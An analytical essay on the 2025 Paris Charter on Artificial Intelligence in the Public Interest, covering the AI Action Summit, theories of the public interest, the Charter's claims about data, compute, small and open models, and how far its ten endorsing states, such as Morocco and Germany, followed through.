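# The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest (2025)

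## The Paris summit and the idea of public interest AI

*The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025) is a short political text that ten states endorsed on 11 February 2025, the last day of the AI Action Summit in Paris. It concerns public interest AI, which is built and governed to meet needs a community has publicly agreed on, and not mainly to earn a private return. The endorsers agreed on a few principles, including openness and accountability, and supported a "global initiative" to put them into practice. According to the French Foreign Ministry's briefing memo *L’intelligence artificielle* (2025), the ten were committing themselves to Current AI, a funding body launched at the summit.

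The Charter is separate from *La Charte de Paris sur l'IA et le journalisme* (2023), which came from media representatives. It is also separate from AEPO-ARTIS's *Charte internationale Culture et Innovation* (2025), a set of copyright principles signed by rightsholders' societies rather than states.

### From safety to five tracks

The Paris meeting was the third in a series of international AI summits. Britain held the first, on the safety risks of AI, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and co-hosted the second with South Korea in Seoul in May 2024. France wanted a wider agenda. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists five topics for Paris: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety remained on the agenda, mostly as part of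 the track on trust.

India co-chaired the summit. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, it sat on the steering committee and in all five working groups, and co-chaired the group on global governance. India was a particularly suitable partner for the public interest track. The organisers reported strong demand from emerging and developing countries for access to AI without losing their independence, and Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, warned at the summit against leaving the global South behind.

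The summit also had commercial aims. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the event, told a parliamentary committee the week before that France had a clear economic objective, to put itself and Europe on the world map of AI (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). In his speech closing the first day, Macron talked mostly about €109 billion of private investment, data centres, nuclear electricity and speed (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025). He left the question of how to protect the public interest to the next day's meeting of heads of state and government, and the Charter came out the same day as that meeting.

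Five thematic envoys worked under Bouverot, one for each track, and Martin Tisné was responsible for public interest AI. The press kit describes three problems that his track was meant to address. Inequality was growing between those who control AI and those who only use it. A few private companies were making most of the progress, which left many countries with no leverage over a critical technology. Projects that might help with problems such as cancer research were too scattered and had too little data to get far. France proposed a global platform that would incubate public interest projects and produce shared datasets, open models and tools for citizen participation, which any state or organisation could reuse.

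Tisné's team consulted dozens of countries and hundreds of businesses and civil society organisations to shape that platform. A contact group of more than 200 people met three times between June 2024 and the summit. The Paris Peace Forum, which organises an annual conference on global governance, ran a call for projects and selected about 50. There were also consultations for the summit as a whole. Five meetings with civil society drew more than 500 organisations, and the Foreign Ministry counted 11,000 citizens who contributed to an online exercise.

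The official figures differ slightly. The press kit lists more than 700 participants across the five contact groups and some 40 countries and institutions on the steering committee, while the French Foreign Ministry's web page *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists more than 800 and some 30. Both sets of figures show that the organisers consulted widely, but they don't show who drafted the Charter or whose advice changed it, which matters more than the discrepancy in a text about participation. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* names Tisné, the envoy who ran the consultation, as the founder of Current AI, which came out of that consultation.

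### The summit statement

The Charter was separate from the main declaration of the AI Action Summit, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which is non-binding and covers only civil uses of AI. The Statement's priorities are narrowing digital divides, keeping AI safe and trustworthy, avoiding market concentration, protecting jobs, limiting environmental damage and coordinating international governance. Public interest AI, the Charter's whole subject, is only one item in the Statement, which mentions a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" that unnamed founding members had launched.

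The number of endorsers depends on which kinds of signatory are counted. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gave 58, the number of states. The Prime Minister of Canada's (2025) list has 60 because it adds the European Union and the African Union Commission. The French Foreign Ministry's memo gives 64 countries and international organisations. This is consistent with the release from the Élysée, the French president's office, which lists the 58 states and six international bodies (UNESCO, the UN, the European Commission, the African Union Commission, the OECD and the Council of Europe). The Élysée's list also includes research institutes, campaign groups and the company Hugging Face, for a total of 73. The figure of 62 in Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* is harder to explain, but it may date from when only some of the international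 bodies had signed.

China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. JD Vance, the American vice president, warned the summit against "excessive regulation", and the British government cited "national interest" as its reason for not signing.

All ten of the Charter's endorsers also signed the broader summit statement. The other 48 states that signed the statement, including Canada, Japan, Brazil and China, did not endorse the Charter. The absence of the United States and Britain dominated the news from Paris, but it therefore explains little about why the Charter had so few endorsers.

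### What "public interest" means

Political theorists have argued about the public interest for centuries without agreeing on a definition. *Introduction to the special issue on AI systems for the public interest* (Züger and Asghari, 2024) distinguishes three approaches. Normative accounts define the public interest as a standard that exists apart from the sum of private wishes and that officials ought to pursue. Consensualist accounts define it as what the majority wants, as revealed by voting. Process-based accounts locate it in how a society weighs competing interests, for instance through a fair procedure.

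Züger and Asghari, of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, draw on Barry Bozeman, a public administration theorist who combines normative and procedural approaches. For Bozeman, the public interest is whatever best serves the long-run survival and well-being of a group of people who form a public. What that is varies from case to case and can change within a case as conditions change, so people have to work it out by deliberation. They argue as members of a public about what would serve all of them, and may change their minds as they do.

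Suppose a city wants software that predicts traffic to help it plan its roads. The planners will use the system, but the people with most at stake may be residents whose street becomes a through route, or cyclists who lose a lane. On Bozeman's account, the planners can't decide for everyone what the public interest is, however well they mean, and have to hear from the other people affected. Another city might reach a different answer and be equally right, and so might the same city in ten years.

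*Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) treats the public interest as an idea that guides decisions, not as a status that a project can attain and then keep. The Charter's endorsers similarly wrote that the public interest differs between communities, countries and contexts, and that it requires public participation.

A concept this flexible needs some discipline if it is to be of use to anyone building software. The Berlin researchers propose five criteria, to which they later added a sixth:

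1. **Public justification.** The people behind a system explain openly why it serves a public interest, why it needs AI at all and why it beats the alternatives.
2. **Equality.** The system serves equality in its purpose and its design, which is more than avoiding discrimination.
3. **Deliberation and co-design.** Those whom the system affects can influence its design and governance, and don't merely receive information about it.
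4. **Technical safeguards.** The data are good, the results accurate, and privacy and security hold.
5. **Openness to validation.** Outsiders can check whether the system does what its makers intended.
6. **Sustainability.** The system's environmental costs count too, since the long-run survival of a public depends on them.

Technical safeguards are roughly what people mean by "safe" AI, and fairness is a common principle in AI ethics. The idea of public interest AI mainly adds public justification and co-design. In Züger and Asghari's view, ethics guidelines mostly concern individual conduct and leave a gap between values and their implementation. An engineer can follow such guidelines closely and still build something the public never asked for.

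The contrast with safety is less clear, because safety has more than one meaning. Just before the summit, Dobbe (2025), a researcher at Delft University of Technology, complained in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that experts treat safety as a technical property of models. Dobbe argues that it belongs to whole systems, including the operators, users and organisations around the software. This broader idea of safety is much closer to the public interest, but it is still about controlling hazards, which someone can do very well without asking whether a system should exist.

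The criteria can be applied to SyRI, a system the Dutch government used from 2014 to look for welfare and tax fraud, mainly in poor neighbourhoods, by combining data from many sources. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped it for violating the right to private life. Neither side disputed that catching fraud is in the public interest, but the system failed nearly all the other criteria. Citizens had no part in the design, and outsiders could not check the results because the government kept the workings secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise use them to avoid detection. The system also failed to detect fraud.

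### Two worries about the idea

If the public interest has no fixed content, anyone can claim to serve it. Ulrike Klinger and Philipp Hacker, professors at the European New School of Digital Studies, warn in *Interview with Ulrike Klinger and Philipp Hacker* (Züger, 2024) that "public interest AI" could become a marketing label. There is evidence that something similar was already happening before the summit. Züger and Asghari found that many "AI for good" projects gave no explicit reason for thinking they served the public, and that developers often relied on a "gut feeling" that they were contributing to society. Some used the lack of an agreed definition as an excuse for not offering one.

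The criteria address part of this worry, because a project that gives no reasons fails the requirement of public justification, whatever its merits. They don't specify how much participation is enough. Züger and colleagues have since turned the criteria into an audit, in which researchers interview a project's team and rate the results against a catalogue. They decline to issue labels or certificates, which is consistent with the theory and leaves governments and funders to make and defend the final judgement.

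The other worry is that public interest AI simply means more AI. Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher who sat on the summit's panel on the subject, makes this case in *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, which describes three common uses of the phrase. The first is giving universities and civil society the resources to build their own systems, which often copy what industry already does. The second is applying AI to social problems, such as those covered by the UN's development goals, and the third is making existing systems less biased. In all three, more technology is part of the answer. Birhane would rather see money go to independent audits, investigative journalism, unions and legal action, and wants the public to be able to refuse a system as well as help design it.

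The theory supports Birhane on this point, because a demand for public justification is empty if "we don't need AI for this" is never an acceptable answer. The platform that France proposed was largely a supplier of data, models and tools, the kind she doubts. Her further complaint that the summit overlooked the concentration of corporate power is harder to support from the texts, since the Charter and the statement both mention market concentration, but it may well be a fair criticism of the discussions at the summit.

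### Three terms

The Charter repeatedly refers to *compute*, the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. At the parliamentary hearing, Benoît Tabaka of Google France said a company must raise tens or even hundreds of millions of euros to develop models, in large part because of the cost of compute.

An *open model* is one that other people can download and reuse. The minimum is the model's trained weights, the numbers that training has adjusted and that determine its output. Some developers also publish their code and training data, and many don't. Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking in a personal capacity, told the same hearing that the Chinese model DeepSeek was not purely open source, because its makers had not released all the data. Openness has a practical advantage that also came up that morning. Sophia Chikirou, a member of parliament, asked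 what had become of Bloom, a model that French public researchers had helped to build and that had since dropped out of the news. Bouverot replied that it was still on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and that researchers were still using it. (Chikirou had looked the day before and did not believe it.)

*Data governance* means the rules and bodies that determine who may use a dataset, for what purpose and under what safeguards. Birhane gives the example of a large, accurate and representative collection of patient records. If it ends up with companies that put profit first, they may gain a great deal from it and the patients nothing, even though such a collection sounds like a public good.

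## What the Charter says

The ten states began *The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* by declaring that AI must be in the public interest. They then objected that the most advantaged people typically get the benefits of technology, while the most disadvantaged too often suffer the harms. They gave no figures, but the gap between countries is wide. High-income countries have 17% of the world's population but account for 87% of notable AI models and 91% of venture capital funding, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Use has spread much further than production. In mid-2025, more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam. The states' objection is therefore more convincing about who builds and owns AI than about who uses it.

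The endorsers promised to prevent and mitigate harms, and accepted that nobody should develop or deploy AI "in areas where it is incompatible with international human rights law". This is the closest they came to a prohibition, but it adds little to their existing obligations under human rights treaties. They named no area that it rules out, so a government that wants to use face recognition on crowds can endorse the sentence and maintain that its system is compatible with that law.

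Most of the Charter is about building things. Its endorsers wanted an "affirmative vision" alongside the safeguards: open public goods and infrastructure, an alternative to existing market concentration, democratic participation, accountability and environmentally sustainable technology. They then narrowed this to infrastructure "in areas with demonstrated benefits in the public interest", without specifying who must demonstrate them or how. That phrase could be read loosely enough to allow nearly any project, or strictly enough to require evidence that a project helps before anyone funds it. The strict reading might please a sceptic like Abeba Birhane.

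### Data or compute

The Charter's endorsers wrote that the "main bottleneck" to scaling AI models is high-quality data "with adequate data governance structures". They said people have assumed that the main barrier is a lack of affordable compute, and they accepted that the market for compute is too concentrated. They cited no evidence that data is the main bottleneck.

Martin Tisné, the summit's envoy for public interest AI, said in Kahn's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025), which Fortune published the day before, that much of the data people would want for curing cancer or analysing government policy isn't on the internet. He added that governments often hold this data but make it hard to get at, and that they could also create valuable datasets that companies can't.

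Tisné was talking about public goods, but the sentence in the Charter is about scaling AI models in general, which makes it much harder to defend. Britain has strong AI researchers but no laboratory that builds frontier models, the most capable of their time, and opening more datasets would not make up for its shortage of computing power. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol draws about 5 megawatts, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and a single cluster for training a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much. The British government has committed £2 billion to expand public compute twentyfold by 2030.

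Language models have improved a great deal since they began to run short of new high-quality text, so the shortage can't have been as binding as it looked. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that models had already absorbed most of this text, after which further scaling brought diminishing returns.

Economists would also ask how far one input can substitute for another. If data and compute are strong complements, more of one does little good without more of the other, and whichever a developer lacks can be the bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats data as one possible limit on AI progress, alongside the compute for training, running and experimenting with models. It cites researchers who disagree about whether data will run short.

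Poorer countries often lack both. By the World Bank's count, high-income countries host 77% of the world's capacity in co-location data centres, where customers rent space for their machines. Lower-middle-income countries, a group that included India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria when they endorsed the Charter, host 5%. *Smarter, Smaller, Stronger*, a UNESCO study (Verdadero, Drobnjak and colleagues, 2025), cites a figure that only 5% of people with AI skills in Africa have adequate computing resources. Each shortage also worsens the other. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that speakers of languages with little training data pay more for each unit of useful output, at prices that providers set in dollars.

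Governments also do not always have the data that Tisné hoped they would release, and no data governance structure can release data that was never collected. *Themed Challenges to Solve Data Scarcity in Africa* (2025) describes hospitals that are short of processors, fast internet and the machines that produce clinical data. Where they have an MRI scanner, unreliable electricity keeps breaking it.

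Europe is a useful test case because its governments have supplied public compute as well as data. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of publicly supported models for Finnish, French, Swedish and other languages. The projects succeeded in their own languages, but dividing the available compute among them left none with enough to build a frontier model. A larger consortium, OpenEuroLLM, now has over 10 million processor-hours on four European supercomputers, but its models are still unremarkable compared with the best open models from companies.

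So Tisné is probably right about many of the projects he had in mind. A specialised model for reading scans, for example, needs many scans but only modest compute. But the Charter's sentence is probably wrong about what keeps most countries from building general-purpose AI. It was also convenient for these ten states to believe, since governments hold data and few of them could hope to match the companies' spending on chips.

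### Smaller models

The endorsers also favoured smaller models, which developers can design for "specific local and cultural contexts" and which "will have a much less pernicious impact on the environment" because they need less compute and data. Kahn reports a further reason from Tisné, that developers can more easily make sure a small model isn't biased. (The preference for small models sits a little awkwardly with the claim about data. If they need less of it, a shortage should hold them back less. What they need is the right data, which may be just as hard to find.)

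There is good evidence that small models can do useful local work. Verdadero and colleagues compared a general-purpose model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with models tuned for a single task such as summarising or translating. On data similar to their training data, the specialised models gave better results and used 15 to 50 times less energy. Their performance fell on unfamiliar data, and they were less suitable for jobs that mix several tasks. The general-purpose model had only 8 billion weights, which is small for a commercial chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how specialised models compare with the best general-purpose models available.

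A larger model often performs little better than a smaller one. In *Small is Sufficient*, da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues (2025) list two versions of a translation model, T5, that scored 32.0 and 32.1 on the same benchmark, although the larger one used four times the energy. They estimate that picking an efficient model for each task would have cut AI's energy use in 2025 by 27.8%. The savings range from 1% to 98%, depending on how mature the task is and which models people already use.

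A small model can also run on a phone without an internet connection. This matters in Africa, where only 38% of people are online, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a farmer in rural Kenya who uses an offline model of local soils, crops and weather on a phone, instead of a remote model trained on data from farms in the American Midwest.

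The environmental claim is less secure, partly because a model's energy use doesn't depend only on its size. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) estimates that on long queries OpenAI's GPT-4o mini used about 20% more energy than the larger GPT-4o, because it ran on older chips.

A bigger difficulty is that efficiency savings can lead people to consume more. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made coal worth using for more things. Husom, Nylund and Prillard (2026), in *Wasted large language models*, argue that the same has happened with language models, whose greater efficiency has not reduced total consumption. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) finds a similar pattern in training, where better hardware and algorithms seem to have encouraged developers to use more compute.

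The endorsers' comparison still holds for two models doing the same job on similar hardware. But a small model in a clinic that had no AI before doesn't replace a larger one, so it slightly increases total environmental impact. The benefit to patients may well justify that.

### Openness

The endorsers praised openness for its benefits to science, innovation and competition. They complained that it currently depends on "a few actors' decision to partly open their foundation models", the large general models that other developers build on. They wanted a "resilient ecosystem" of standards, tools and good practice to support open models.

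Their worry about depending on a few companies has held up well. Tan and colleagues point out that Meta can revoke its licence for the Llama models. According to press reports, Llama 4 will be the last of the family. The Chinese company Alibaba withdrew free access to its coding tool, Qwen Code, in April 2026.

This principle seems hard to break because the Charter says an ecosystem "is needed" without saying who must supply it. A ministry could buy a closed system from a foreign company, or a company could stop publishing its models' weights, without breaching the principle, though a law against open models might breach it.

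Tan and colleagues have a more basic objection to relying on openness. Ordinary open source software costs almost nothing to run, so publishing the code gives it to everyone. An AI model needs processors for as long as people use it, and engineers to adapt and maintain it. They compare this to a free library so large that nobody can find a book without hiring a guide. They argue that the public therefore has to pay for hosting, adaptation and data too, or openness will mostly help those who already have the means. Joshua Tan, the lead author, lists Current AI as an affiliation, so the criticism comes from inside the project that the Charter supports.

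One answer is that commercial hosts already run open models cheaply. Tan and colleagues reply that such services can change their terms or disappear. That is true, but it may not matter to a school that could switch to another host. They also accept that people can run smaller open models, the kind the endorsers prefer, on their own machines. Their case is stronger for large models, and for building models rather than using them. LAION, a non-profit that trained its models on public supercomputers, has an audio model with 14 million downloads a month. Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, gets about 900,000, while one of Meta's Llama models gets 6 million. The comparison is rough because these models do different jobs, but it suggests that public compute can make a non-profit competitive.

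Another objection is that governments would do this badly. Tan and colleagues call the concern valid and point to GPS, the internet and the European physics laboratory CERN as public successes. Nobody has yet run a comparable institution for AI at that scale, so their argument relies heavily on the analogy.

Near its end, the Charter says the global initiative will give "structured access" to resources including compute, datasets, models and auditing tools. It doesn't specify how much compute the initiative will provide or who will pay for it.

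### Accountability and participation

The endorsers want accountability at every step of AI design, development and deployment. They propose no new rules, and expect to achieve this by enforcing existing national and international frameworks and supporting research, oversight and civil society. Since only governments can enforce the law, this principle applies mainly to the ten states, and a state would break it by letting its own agencies ignore its data protection law. The states that had already done the most to regulate AI also have the most to enforce. Finland, France, Germany and Slovenia have the European Union's AI Act, while a state without an AI law has only more general laws.

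There is a case for relying on existing law, because the right to private life, which is much older than AI, was enough to stop SyRI. But by then the Dutch government had used the system, and kept its workings secret, for about six years.

Secrecy is also a problem with commercial models. Tan and colleagues describe how outside auditors often can't tell which version of a model they are testing or whether it behaves the same way in use, and how the company can withdraw their access. A regulator would be in much the same position without a legal right to inspect the model, which the Charter doesn't provide.

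The Charter covers participation and transparency in a single sentence, which calls them "prerequisites for democratic governance" of public interest AI. Taken literally, this means that a system is not in the public interest, however useful, if the people it affects can neither understand nor influence it. But the Charter sets no minimum for either, so a ministry could settle a design in private, hold one public meeting and consider the requirement met.

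The only firmer promise in the Charter is that the global initiative will let affected communities, academics and others deliberate on how to "embed and enforce public interest". This gives the task to a new organisation and does not require the endorsers' own ministries to change what they do.

Participation often fades as principles turn into rules. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, describes how an expert group advised on updating a standard for open technologies that serve the UN's development goals. The group's discussion paper included user feedback and participatory governance in responsible AI, but its recommendations had no separate requirement for either.

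### A hypothetical case: hospital records

A health ministry in a lower-middle-income country might open its hospital records so that a university can train a small diagnostic model. Nurses in rural clinics would describe a patient's symptoms in the local language, and the model would suggest which tests to order. The endorsers seem to have had something close to this in mind.

The project is the kind the Charter supports because it is small, local, built on data that a government holds and aimed at people who usually benefit last. The ministry must comply with privacy and data protection law, which the endorsers call a "necessary precondition" for people to trust AI. Privacy therefore takes priority over openness to the extent that the ministry can't publish patients' names and diagnoses. How well patients are protected depends on existing law, because the endorsers refer to "national and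 international frameworks" without setting a standard of their own.

Within the law, the ministry still has to decide how open to be. If it publishes records with the names removed, other researchers can check and improve the model, but someone may be able to identify a patient with a rare disease in a small town. If it publishes only the trained weights, the risk is smaller but remains, since models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. Outsiders would also struggle to find out why the model does badly for some patients. If it publishes nothing, patients' privacy is safest, but the project loses most of the openness that the endorsers praised.

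As a compromise, the expert group that Stinckwich and colleagues describe suggested releasing a subset or sample of the data, releasing synthetic data (artificial records that resemble the real ones), or setting up gated access, in which researchers apply for permission to see the records. Developers would also publish enough information for others to replicate the work. Each option has drawbacks. For example, synthetic records may miss the unusual cases that matter most in diagnosis, and gated access gives power to whoever approves the applications.

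The group also favoured a yes-or-no test for whether a model counts as open, but Stinckwich and colleagues think a scale would be better. As of 2025, the standard's administrators had found no AI system that fully met it. Stinckwich and colleagues suspect its training data requirements are one reason. The Charter's endorsers avoided this difficulty by not defining "open".

The endorsers left several other decisions to the ministry. It might not have the compute to train the model in its own country. *Themed Challenges to Solve Data Scarcity in Africa* suggests sharing local datasets with institutions that have better computers, which could mean sending patients' records abroad. The endorsers wanted to enable "necessary data flows", but didn't mention borders. They also didn't decide whether a company may download the finished model and sell a product based on it, which was Birhane's worry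 about patient records. And they didn't decide whether patients should have a say in these decisions beyond what the law requires.

The model may also fail outside the hospital. If its records come mostly from city hospitals, data from patients in a village clinic will be unfamiliar, and Verdadero and colleagues found that specialised models do worse on unfamiliar data. A responsible ministry would test for this before letting nurses rely on the model, but the Charter doesn't require it to.

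### What the text omits

The Charter contains no tests for any model. Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, files it under "design and testing standards", which overstates what it contains. The Charter also sets no limits on the most capable models and no threshold above which a developer must do more, and it does not mention what to do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

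The Charter doesn't use the words "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy", although all ten states used them on the same day in the broader summit statement, as the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada shows. The states may have seen no need to repeat them. A short text about infrastructure and small models can reasonably leave frontier safety to other documents.

But the openness principle extends beyond small models to foundation models, and the endorsers made no exception for those that could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back. Tan and colleagues, who favour openness, acknowledge that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because safety work takes sustained funding that volunteers and small organisations rarely have.

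The omission of copyright is stranger. The endorsers centred their argument on access to data and discussed privacy at some length, but they didn't mention the rights of authors, publishers or musicians. According to Tan and colleagues, unclear copyright is one of the main reasons developers are reluctant to share datasets. For a collection of novels or news archives in a minority language, it could be a bigger obstacle than privacy or compute.

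## What the ten states promised and what they did

Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland endorsed the Charter. Finland, France, Germany and Slovenia were the only four of the EU's 27 members to do so. The EU itself did not endorse it, although it had signed the broader summit statement. India co-chaired the summit.

Half of the ten states are in the global South, which makes the group more balanced than the Paris summit was. Switzerland's communications office, BAKOM (2026), observed that industrialised countries had dominated the summit and that few representatives of the global South attended, apart from India.

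Neither the United States nor China endorsed the Charter. Their absence matters most for the principle of openness. The endorsers complained that a few companies decide how open AI will be, and many of those companies are American or Chinese. The ten states can regulate what Meta or Alibaba sells in their markets but have little influence over whether either company publishes its next model.

### Eight, nine or ten governments

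Sources disagree about how many governments were involved, mostly because some count the Charter's endorsers and others count the supporters of Current AI, the funding body launched at the same summit. MLex's *Paris charter on public-interest AI, open models endorsed by ten nations* (2025) counted the Charter's endorsers on the day.

Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership to promote public interest* (2025) refers to eight governments that had agreed before the summit to support the partnership, but it lists nine "country partners". The ninth is France, already one of the main backers. Morocco's state news agency, MAP (2025), names the other eight as founding members: Chile, Finland, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland.

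Ten states endorsed the Charter, but Current AI's list omits India and has nine. Some copies of the AI Action Summit's statement also name nine founding members of the public interest AI platform, but these include India and not Switzerland. Computer Weekly reported nine governments and then named ten.

None of these sources explains the differences. Officials may have finished the documents at different times, while the last states were still deciding. India may also have been willing to endorse the idea of public interest AI without associating itself with a particular fund.

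### What they promised

*The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* commits the ten states to uphold the values it sets out. They also support establishing a "global initiative", which they don't name. Their only promise with a deadline is to work out what each of them could contribute and agree on "shared objectives in select areas of collaboration" by 30 June 2025.

That gave them 139 days, which was enough for such a modest promise. A contribution could be money, data, compute or the time of a few officials. Suppose Kenya had decided to offer recordings of Swahili speech, and the other nine had agreed that languages were a good subject to work on together. On a literal reading they would have met the deadline, even if Kenya had not handed over any recordings and nobody had published anything. Because so little was required, a breach is also hard to prove.

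The French Foreign Ministry interprets the promise more strictly, writing in a May 2025 memo that the ten signed a charter committing them to support Current AI. There is good evidence that the organisers meant this. The Charter calls its endorsers "country partners", and Current AI uses the same term for the states on its launch list. Much of the planned work also overlaps, as both texts propose wider access to datasets, open tools and independent auditing. The Élysée published the Charter and the announcement of Current AI on the same day, on separate pages, according to links in the *Brief of Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* by SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre.

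But the memo is only the French government's account, and France was hosting Current AI in Paris and helping to fund it. The text that the other nine states endorsed doesn't mention Current AI. Slovenia or Chile, for example, could fairly reply that it had promised to support an initiative of some kind but had not promised any money. The French reading is weakest for India, because India isn't on the launch list.

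### What kind of document it is

Nothing in the Charter suggests that the ten states intended it to be binding under international law, which would make it a treaty whatever they called it. It has no provision for ratification, the step by which a state formally accepts a treaty, and no procedure for joining or leaving. It creates no secretariat, budget or duty to report. The text ends with the names of ten countries but no ministers, so it isn't clear which ministry in each country was responsible for carrying it out. Digital Policy Alert classes it as a "bi- or plurilateral agreement", which is reasonable if it only means that several governments agreed to it.

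The charter can only have an effect through politics, because it can't give citizens grounds to sue, oblige parliaments to spend money or penalise states that ignore it. An official who wants money for an open dataset can tell the finance ministry that the country has already endorsed the idea. Campaigners can cite the charter when a government that endorsed it buys an opaque system. A new organisation such as Current AI can open talks with the ten governments more easily if they have already said they support something like it.

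Such effects can be large. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed on principles for security and human rights in Europe, was not a treaty either. Dissidents in the Soviet bloc still founded groups to monitor whether their governments were keeping to it, and Western diplomats raised violations at later meetings. The Final Act had two advantages over the Charter. Many of its provisions were specific enough for an outsider to see when a government had broken them, and the states had agreed to meet in Belgrade in 1977 to review progress, whereas the Charter's endorsers scheduled no review.

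### After the deadline

No known public record shows that the ten states agreed shared objectives or listed their contributions, either by the 30 June 2025 deadline or later. Digital Policy Alert's timeline for the Charter lists only its adoption. The states could have met the deadline in private, but then outsiders can't tell what they agreed or hold them to it. That would be awkward, because the Charter calls transparency a prerequisite for democratic governance.

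One reason for the silence may be that governments wanting to offer data or money had no permanent management at Current AI to negotiate with. In social media posts, Current AI (2025) announced an interim committee on 13 May, seven weeks before the deadline, and was advertising for its first chief executive on 16 July, two weeks after the deadline.

#### Morocco

Morocco came closest to doing what the ten had promised. On 2 July 2025, two days after the deadline, it announced a memorandum of understanding with Current AI at a national conference on AI in Salé. MEA Tech Watch's *Morocco Joins Global Ethical AI Initiative Through Partnership with Current AI* (2025) reports that Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, the minister for digital transition, signed it. Seghrouchni had led the Moroccan delegation in Paris.

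Yabiladi's *Current AI and Morocco partner to promote public-interest AI in Africa* reports that, under the agreement, Moroccan money would support pilot programmes on linguistic diversity, healthcare and accountability. The pilots were to produce evidence and test solutions, which suits a field where people are still working out what public interest AI requires in practice.

The amount Morocco contributed is unclear. MEA Tech Watch describes the government funding as "substantial", but neither it nor Yabiladi gives a figure. Morocco's status is also a little uncertain. MAP called it a founding member in February, and Martin Tisné, who chaired Current AI's interim committee, welcomed it as one in July. But iAfrica reported that Morocco's role would become formal only at Current AI's first general assembly. Yabiladi expected that meeting later in July, but there seems to be no public record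 of it.

The reports connect the memorandum to Current AI and don't mention the Charter. The conference, which gave the minister an audience, may explain the timing better than the deadline does. The French Foreign Ministry also lists Morocco among seven states that had expressed interest in joining the Global Partnership on AI, an older intergovernmental group with 44 members, so Morocco might well have signed something similar without the Charter. Still, the memorandum is the clearest case of an endorsing state other than France making a specific arrangement with the body that the Charter was meant to support.

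#### Germany

Germany made many specific promises about AI in the same months under a different declaration. The development ministry (BMZ)'s account of the Paris summit, *AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), mentions neither the Charter nor Current AI. It promotes the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI for the SDGs (the UN's development goals), which Germany was preparing with the UN Development Programme for a conference in June 2025.

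The ministry's commitments under that declaration are the kind the Charter's endorsers might have made by their own deadline. BMZ (2025) promised to release 30 open AI datasets by 2026, on subjects such as hunger and clean energy, and to share 12 "building blocks" for climate action, meaning datasets and models that others can reuse. It also promised to help two partner countries build the capacity to regulate AI in health. Anyone can count the datasets in 2026 to check whether Germany kept its promise, but a promise to uphold values can't be checked that way.

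It would be wrong to credit these projects to the Charter just because they fit it. The ministry tied them to the Hamburg Declaration, and another part of the German government may have been responsible for the Charter. (Germany also held an election twelve days after the Paris summit and had a new government by May, which can't have helped.)

The British and Canadian governments had not endorsed the Charter, but they also supported the kind of work it promotes. According to BMZ, the AI for Development Funders Collaborative, a group of donors, announced $10 million to bring more African languages into AI, with contributions from both governments.

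#### The other endorsers

France did more for Current AI than any other endorser, since it is the only state among its core partners. The French Foreign Ministry expected the new foundation to fund work on multilingual AI, child protection, safety tools and controlled sharing of data in education, health and science. France also led a separate coalition on environmentally sustainable AI, launched at the same summit. By May 2025 it had nearly 140 partners, including 14 countries. The coalition is also open to companies and UN agencies, which makes it easier to expand than a list of endorsing states.

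Chile, Finland, Kenya, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland were listed as country partners at Current AI's launch. The listing shows political support, but not what any of them would give, if anything. India wasn't listed, but its public language-technology programme, Bhashini, later built a prototype device with Current AI.

### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the next summit in the series in February 2026, giving the endorsers an opportunity to return to the Charter. The summit declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) mentions neither the Charter nor Current AI. It uses the phrase "public interest" once, in a passage on security. The Charter is also missing from the twelve documents in IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of what the summit produced.

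One of the twelve is a different charter, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The declaration describes it as a voluntary and non-binding framework for widening access to basic AI resources and supporting "locally relevant innovation". The declaration does not connect it to the Paris Charter, though the Paris endorsers had wanted much the same and India could easily have presented its charter as a continuation of theirs.

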